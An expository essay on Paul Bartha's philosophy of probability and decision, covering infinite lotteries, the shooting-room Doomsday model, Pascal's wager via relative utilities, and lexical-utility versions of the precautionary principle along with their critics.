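One solution, used in the 1999 paper, is to give each ticket an infinitesimal probability. Bartha also suggests that a single ticket may have no probability at all, although we can still compare it with other tickets. For example, it seems fair to receive a dollar if ticket 5 wins and pay a dollar if ticket 8 wins, even if no price would be fair for ticket 5 alone. Countable additivity then doesn't apply, because there are no single-ticket probabilities to add up.

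A common objection is that no physical process could pick a whole number without favouring the smaller ones. Bartha replies that credences can be equal when chances aren't. Suppose you choose at random between two coins that look the same, one with a 90% chance of heads and the other with a 90% chance of tails. Your credence in heads should be 1/2, although you know the coin isn't fair. *Chance and the Continuum Hypothesis* (2021) similarly argues that even if cases like the lottery show that credences need not be countably additive, chances may still have to be.

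The philosopher John Norton raised a harder problem. Tickets 1, 5, 9 and so on are every fourth ticket, so the probability that one of them wins should be 1/4. But you can rearrange the tickets so that these fill the odd-numbered positions in a new list, which would make the probability 1/2.

Bartha concludes that equal chances over an infinite set depend on how its members are arranged. Swapping finitely many tickets or shifting the whole sequence by a fixed number of places preserves the equal chances, but arbitrarily rearranging infinitely many tickets may not. He proves that the permitted changes never give one set two different probabilities.

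This supports part of the shooting-room solution. If Tracy knows that the game lasted three rounds, she can treat the 100 people who entered as interchangeable and conclude that George died with probability 90/100. But the 2004 paper doesn't derive the figure of 5/162 or answer McCutcheon's question about the next roll.

### From the game to human history

The game becomes a model of the Doomsday argument if each group is a generation and the double six is extinction. If every generation makes the total number of people who have ever lived ten times larger, 90% of all humans will belong to the last one. Leslie's reasoning suggests we should expect to be in that generation, even if each generation has only a 1/36 chance of dying out.

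But we know roughly when in history we live, so we are more like George if he knew which round he was in. His credence in death should then be 1/36, because his place in the order is no evidence about the next roll. If Tracy learned his round, her credence should also be 1/36, even after she heard that the game had ended, because it was already certain from that point on that the game would end after finitely many rounds.

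All of this assumes that George's place in the order is independent of the dice. In a note, Bartha and Hitchcock describe an executioner who rolls the dice in advance and rigs the order so that George is certain to take part. They say this version is particularly relevant to the Doomsday argument.

Suppose that the executioner also picks George's place at random from those that will be called. Entering the room is then no evidence of a long game, and George should think he has about a 90% chance of dying. This remains true if he learns which round he is in. If the game goes on for one more round, there are ten times as many places he could have had, so his actual place is only a tenth as probable. Accounting for every possible length gives a probability of death of 65/72, or about 0.9, whichever round he is in.

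Carter and Leslie's argument fits the rigged game, which resembles Olum's experiment with the promise. Bartha and Hitchcock's reply fits the original game, which resembles Olum's random draw.

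## Infinite value and catastrophe: Pascal's wager and precaution

In the shooting room, the number of players is infinite but each stands to lose only an ordinary life. Bartha's later work on decisions keeps the probabilities ordinary and makes the outcomes infinitely good or bad. It began with Pascal's wager, the seventeenth-century argument that you should try to believe in God because the reward, if God exists, would be infinite. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Pascal's Wager*, Blaise Pascal apparently gave four such arguments in one section of his *Pensées*, and this is the third. As a decision table, it looks like this, where a, b and c are ordinary finite values:

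| | God exists | God does not exist |
|---|---:|---:|
| Wager for God | ∞ | a |
| Wager against God | b | c |

Wagering for God doesn't mean believing on the spot. Hájek (2003), in *Waging War on Pascal's Wager*, takes it to mean living, until you die, in a way that fosters belief. If q is your credence that God exists, the expected utilities are

EU(wager for God) = q × ∞ + (1 − q) × a = ∞

EU(wager against God) = q × b + (1 − q) × c, which is finite

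The first line holds for any q above zero, so Pascal seems to have shown that even someone nearly certain there is no God should wager for God.

### The coin toss

Hájek argues that this conclusion doesn't follow, even if you grant Pascal every premise. Suppose you toss a fair coin and wager for God only if it lands heads. Half of infinity is still infinity, so tossing the coin has the same infinite expected utility as wagering outright. Wagering only if your lottery ticket wins also has infinite expected utility. So does having a beer and forgetting about religion, because there is some small chance you will end up religious anyway. Every action then has the highest possible expected utility, so decision theory can't be used to choose between them.

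The obvious repair is to add a rule that when the prize is the same, you should choose the option with the best chance of winning it. The rule is sensible, but Pascal didn't state it, and standard decision theory can't justify it when the prize has infinite value.

One could instead replace ∞ with an infinite number that does get smaller when you halve it. Hájek tried several versions and found a problem with all of them. Number systems like these always contain a larger number, so they can't represent Pascal's view that salvation is the best thing possible. Hájek concluded that Pascal needs a reward that nothing could improve but that is worth less when you have only a chance of it, which seemed impossible to him.

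### Measuring against salvation

Bartha (2007), in *Taking Stock of Infinite Value*, accepts that no single number can do both jobs. He uses ratios instead.

Standard utility theory derives its rule of maximising expected utility from axioms about preferences. They require you to rank all outcomes consistently, to prefer better prizes and better chances, and to evaluate a gamble over gambles by working out the overall probabilities. The last axiom, continuity, requires that whenever you rank one outcome between two others, some gamble between the other two is as good to you as the middle one. Bartha drops only continuity. Pascal has to reject it because he ranks a comfortable life between a dreary one and salvation, yet prefers any chance of salvation, however small, to the comfortable life.

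Relative utility, written U(A, B; Z), is a measure of how good A is compared with B, taking both from a base-point Z that is no better than either. To find it when you prefer B to A, consider gambles that give you B with probability k and otherwise leave you with Z. There is always a unique cut-off, α. Below it, A is at least as good to you as the gamble, and above it the gamble is at least as good as A. Bartha's definition is then

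U(A, B; Z) = 1 if you are indifferent between A and B

U(A, B; Z) = α if you prefer B to A

U(A, B; Z) = 1/α if you prefer A to B, where α is now the cut-off for B in gambles between A and Z, and 1/0 counts as ∞

Suppose you would give up a weekend away for a 30% chance of a long holiday and a 70% chance of staying at home, but not for any smaller chance of the holiday. The weekend then has a utility of 0.3 relative to the holiday, and the holiday has a utility of about 3.3 relative to the weekend. If you would give up a comfortable life for any chance of salvation, however small, the cut-off is zero, and salvation has infinite utility relative to the comfortable life.

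Bartha proves that the relative utility of a gamble is the average of its outcomes' relative utilities, weighted by probability. He can therefore restate the usual rule as maximising expected utility relative to the best possible outcome. The scores below are for someone with a 1% credence in God, taking salvation as the best outcome.

| | God exists (1%) | God does not exist (99%) | Expected relative utility |
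|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Wager for God | 1 | 0 | 0.01 |
| Toss a coin | 0.5 | 0 | 0.005 |
| Wager against God | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Wagering now is better than the coin toss. If having a beer leaves you a one in a thousand chance of wagering later, its score is 0.00001, so wagering now is better than having the beer too.

You can still prefer some earthly lives to others, even though they all count as zero relative to salvation. If you measure against a happy life without God, the other earthly outcomes have their usual finite ratios. But salvation is then infinite again, so the coin toss ties with wagering. This is why Bartha's rule measures everything against the best outcome.

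Because Bartha never gives salvation a value of its own, no one can point to a larger one. He can therefore say consistently that salvation is the best possible outcome and that half a chance of it is worth half as much, which answers the logical part of Hájek's objection.

It doesn't give anyone a reason to accept Pascal's preferences. Bartha says in the same paper that the usual presentation gets things backwards, because calling salvation infinitely valuable already means preferring any chance of it to any earthly good. The argument would have "no grip whatsoever" on someone who lacks that preference. In June 2026 he told Guerrero that he does not think the wager succeeds. This is consistent with the 2007 paper, which shows that someone with Pascal's preferences can be coherent but does not require anyone else to share them.

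### Many gods

Denis Diderot pointed out in the eighteenth century that Pascal's reasoning works for any god who offers believers an infinite reward. If several gods might exist, every religion has infinite expected utility and there seems to be no way to choose.

Bartha treats this the same way he treats the coin toss. Suppose you have a 1% credence in one god and 0.5% in another, and each saves only its own followers. Wagering for the first scores 0.01 and for the second 0.005, so the first is the better choice. But if you also have a 2% credence in a god who saves only atheists, atheism scores 0.02 and is the best choice.

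Bartha accepts this result. He thinks the objection shows that Pascal's version tacitly assumes every other route to an infinite reward has probability zero. His own version doesn't need that assumption, but it loses much of what made the wager attractive, since a credence in God above zero is no longer enough.

He also considers gods who offer heavens of different quality. Suppose both offer endless life, but one gives a large, finite amount of happiness at each moment and the other gives infinite happiness at each moment. Choosing the second god, however unlikely, would mean giving up a guaranteed place in the ordinary heaven for a tiny chance of the better one, with an ordinary earthly life if you lose. Bartha wouldn't take that gamble, and he proposes an optional principle under which both heavens count as equally good when compared with earthly life. You should then choose the more probable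 god, as before. In a 2012 chapter listed on PhilPeople, he returned to the many-gods problem using the replicator dynamics, equations from evolutionary biology under which strategies that do better than average become more common.

In *Surreal Decisions* (2020), Chen and Rubio use John Conway's surreal numbers to represent the value of salvation. These include the real numbers, infinitesimals and infinite numbers such as ω, and they follow the ordinary rules of algebra, so half of ω is less than ω, and ω + 1 is more. With a 1% credence in God, the expected value of wagering is 0.01ω plus a finite amount, and that of tossing a coin to decide whether to wager is 0.005ω plus a finite amount, so wagering is better.

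In one of Chen and Rubio's examples, Zeus saves his followers and damns everyone else, Athena saves everyone, and Apollo saves only atheists. Someone with credences of 50% in Zeus, 30% in Athena, 10% in Apollo and 10% in no god should follow Zeus, which is worth 0.7ω + 10. If the credences are 10%, 20%, 20% and 50%, in the same order, atheism is best, at 0.3ω + 50. Chen and Rubio conclude that the wager is coherent but that we still have to weigh the evidence about which gods, if any, exist.

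They also explain why a very large finite reward can't replace an infinite one. Theresa has a 60% credence in Odin and 40% in Ra, who both offer the same heaven, and no amount of money would persuade her to switch to Ra. If salvation had a finite value and each extra dollar were worth as much to her as the last, some amount would persuade her.

The surreal approach handles small differences better than Bartha's does. It ranks a coin toss between infinity and 10,000 above one between infinity and nothing. Bartha scores both at 0.5 and has to break the tie by discarding the option that is never better and sometimes worse. But the surreal approach also implies that salvation plus an apple is better than salvation alone, which Chen and Rubio accept but Pascal, as Hájek reads him, would not. It also makes the gamble on the better heaven harder to refuse. If one heaven is infinitely better than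 another, any ordinary probability of reaching the better one outweighs the other, and you can resist only by making your credence in the better one infinitesimal.

### From reward to disaster

Bartha told Guerrero that most people aren't very excited about infinite rewards and are "much more interested in infinitely bad things". Arguments about infinitely bad things have the same structure as Pascal's wager, because a small chance of something terrible can seem to outweigh everything else. He thinks all the objections to the wager apply to these arguments too.

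The 2007 paper already contains an example. A robber threatens Alex, who can flee or co-operate. If the robber is nasty and fit, Alex will die either way. If the robber is nasty but slow, Alex will escape by fleeing and die by co-operating. If the robber isn't nasty, Alex will survive either way. If murder has a value of minus infinity, both options have an expected value of minus infinity, so comparing expected values doesn't help Alex choose. But if one measures from murder as the base-point and counts every outcome in which Alex lives as 1, fleeing is better when the robber is nasty but slow, and just as good in the other two cases.

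In 2017 Bartha and Tyler DesRoches applied relative utilities to the environment. Some environmental ethicists and economists give nature infinite value to express an absolute duty to protect it. But if a large habitat and a small one are both infinitely valuable, saving the large one is no better than saving the small one, according to the abstract on PhilPeople. A slim chance of saving a species would also be as good as a near certainty, the same problem as in Hájek's coin toss. With relative utilities, each habitat can be infinitely valuable compared with money while the larger one is worth, for example, twice as much as the smaller.

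This led Bartha to the precautionary principle, which the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Precautionary Principles* summarises as "better safe than sorry". The idea is to guard against a serious harm even when we don't know whether it would occur. The usual objection is that precautions have dangers of their own. Sunstein (2003), in *Beyond the Precautionary Principle*, argued that strong versions of the principle forbid every option, including doing nothing, because every option creates some risk.

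### Values in two parts

In 2021 Bartha and DesRoches restated the precautionary principle using lexical utilities, which are values with ordered components. The first component records whether there is a catastrophe, and the second records everything else. The second components are compared only if the first are equal.

Bartha explained this to Guerrero with a deliberately unflattering example. Someone looking for an apartment near the University of British Columbia regards living more than five kilometres away as a disaster. Apartments beyond that distance get −1 in the first component, and all others get 0. The second component covers how nice the apartment is, how new it is and so on. A beautiful apartment six kilometres away might be worth (−1, 90) and a dingy one at four kilometres (0, 20), so the person takes the dingy one.

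When you are uncertain, you take the expected value of each component. Stefánsson (2024), in *A trilemma for the lexical utility model of the precautionary principle*, says that you then choose the option with the lower probability of catastrophe or, if the probabilities are equal, the one with the higher expected value in other respects. This is still a form of expected utility maximisation, and the only standard axiom it breaks is continuity, as in the 2007 work.

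Hájek had considered lexical utilities for the wager, and Bartha rejected them because they allowed for something better than salvation. That objection matters less for catastrophes, which don't have to be the worst thing imaginable.

Bartha's real cases include the Northern Gateway pipeline, which would have carried bitumen from Alberta to the coast of British Columbia. A local Indigenous leader said nothing would persuade his people to take the chance of a spill. Cost-benefit analysis might also have counted against the pipeline, but Bartha wants a theory on which refusing to trade isn't automatically irrational. If the catastrophe is the loss of a viable old-growth forest, his rule allows logging up to the point where the probability of that loss begins to rise.

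*Trade-offs and the precautionary principle* (Steel and Bartha 2023) extends the lexical model to decisions with more than one possible catastrophe. If the catastrophes are equally bad, the rule is to minimise the expected number of them. Suppose that successive cuts in carbon emissions would lower the probability of a climate catastrophe by 5, 3 and 1 percentage points, and raise that of an economic catastrophe by 1, 2 and 3. The first two cuts reduce the expected number of catastrophes and the third increases it, so one should stop after the second. If one can adjust the policy as finely as one likes, one should stop where the marginal probabilities are equal, which means that a slightly stricter policy would raise the probability of an economic catastrophe by as much as it lowered that of a climate catastrophe.

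This answers Sunstein's worry about paralysis, because at least one option on a fixed list will have the lowest total. Bartha says that, on this approach, even countries that depend on exporting fossil fuels have reason to seek a fairly aggressive climate target. According to a forthcoming article listed on PhilPeople, cheap wind and solar power strengthens that case for countries that consume fossil fuels but threatens the economies of those that produce them.

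### Is precaution coherent?

Martin Peterson argued in 2006 that the precautionary principle can't serve as a decision rule because it is inconsistent with other requirements of rational choice. Boyer-Kassem disputes this in *Is the Precautionary Principle Really Incoherent?* (2017). In Stefánsson's version, the inconsistency comes from assuming that a better chance of some ordinary benefit can make up for at least some increase in the chance of catastrophe. Someone who accepts both this assumption and the precautionary principle may end up with circular preferences, or may get different advice depending on whether they take decisions one at a time or together. For example, they might approve each of several chemicals but ban the set.

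Bartha and DesRoches avoid the contradiction by denying that ordinary benefits can ever make up for a higher chance of catastrophe. Other defenders of precaution might reply that the principle is meant for situations where we can't say which outcomes are more likely or how to compare their values. *Deep Uncertainty and Incommensurability*, a 2025 paper in *Philosophy of Science*, generalises Peterson's assumptions to cover such situations, so appealing to ignorance may not avoid the contradiction. Bartha and DesRoches don't rely on ignorance, since their rule rejects the trade-off even when the probabilities are precise.

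### Tiny chances

Following a coherent rule can still lead to terrible decisions. Before CERN switched on the Large Hadron Collider in 2008, a few critics feared it might create a black hole and destroy the Earth. CERN's safety review found no danger. Stefánsson thinks the critics were almost certainly wrong, but that nobody could justifiably be 100% certain of it. If running the experiment had even a slightly higher chance of ending humanity than not running it, the lexical rule would have required CERN to abandon the experiment, however great the benefits.

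Stefánsson points out that ignoring risks below some very small probability only moves the problem to that threshold. One more dissenting scientist could raise the probability just above it, and a risk that had been ignored would then override every other consideration. The problem is also more common than the collider example suggests, because two policies will rarely have exactly the same chance of causing a catastrophe. The second component will therefore rarely matter if one takes the rule literally.

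Bartha and his co-authors defend the lexical model on practical grounds. In some urgent decisions, the probabilities and values are too uncertain for a full calculation, and a simple model that concentrates on catastrophe may do better. They also note that all models leave out some unlikely events. Stefánsson agrees that using the model may often be justified for reasons like these. But somebody then has to decide which risks to leave out, which is what the critics and CERN disagreed about in the collider case.

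Bartha doesn't recommend the rule for everyday choices such as driving. He told Guerrero that it suits certain large, one-off decisions, and that people with well-formed preferences should perhaps just use cost-benefit reasoning. He listed AI extinction among current apocalypses, along with pandemics, wars, nuclear risk and genetic engineering, but didn't apply the theory to it. He said the work was at "the alpha stage" and that he wouldn't dare apply it too directly.

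### Where to draw the line

Many harms, unlike human extinction, come in degrees. Stefánsson imagines a government deciding whether to lock down during a pandemic. Suppose it regards 1,000 patients in intensive care as a catastrophe. Its experts agree that there will be at most 999 without a lockdown, and it decides that the economic gain justifies staying open. Then the least reliable expert arrives late and predicts 1,000. If there is any chance that he is right, no economic gain can justify staying open, even though his prediction differs by only one patient.

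Making the threshold vague doesn't solve this. Each policy in a series could add one more patient and a large economic gain. If one more patient never turns an acceptable outcome into a catastrophe, each policy is better than the one before. But the last policy is clearly catastrophic, so it must be worse than the first, which makes the preferences circular. If we instead forbid any choice where it is unclear which option is better, there may be nothing left to choose.

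Bartha responds in *Hypersensitivity and the Lexical Precautionary Principle*, a paper for the journal *Synthese*. Summarising the reply for Guerrero, he said it is "totally wrong" to think that one more death turns an acceptable outcome into a catastrophe. Each death is "a kind of little catastrophe", and more sophisticated models are not sensitive to an arbitrary cut-off. If the first component counts expected deaths, for example, going from 999 to 1,000 makes it only slightly worse.

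This removes the jump at the threshold, but it seems to make the problem of tiny chances worse. If every death is a catastrophe, a policy that raises the expected number of deaths by a thousandth ranks below one that doesn't, whatever the economic benefits. Stefánsson adds that a single death, however tragic, isn't a catastrophe for society as a whole.

Bartha could avoid this by counting some of the harm on the other side as catastrophic too. He does so for lockdowns, where he would include deaths from suicide and missed medical treatment as well as deaths from the virus. Comparing deaths with deaths is fairly straightforward, but to include lost livelihoods he would need to say how many of them are as bad as one death, which cost-benefit analysis also has to do.
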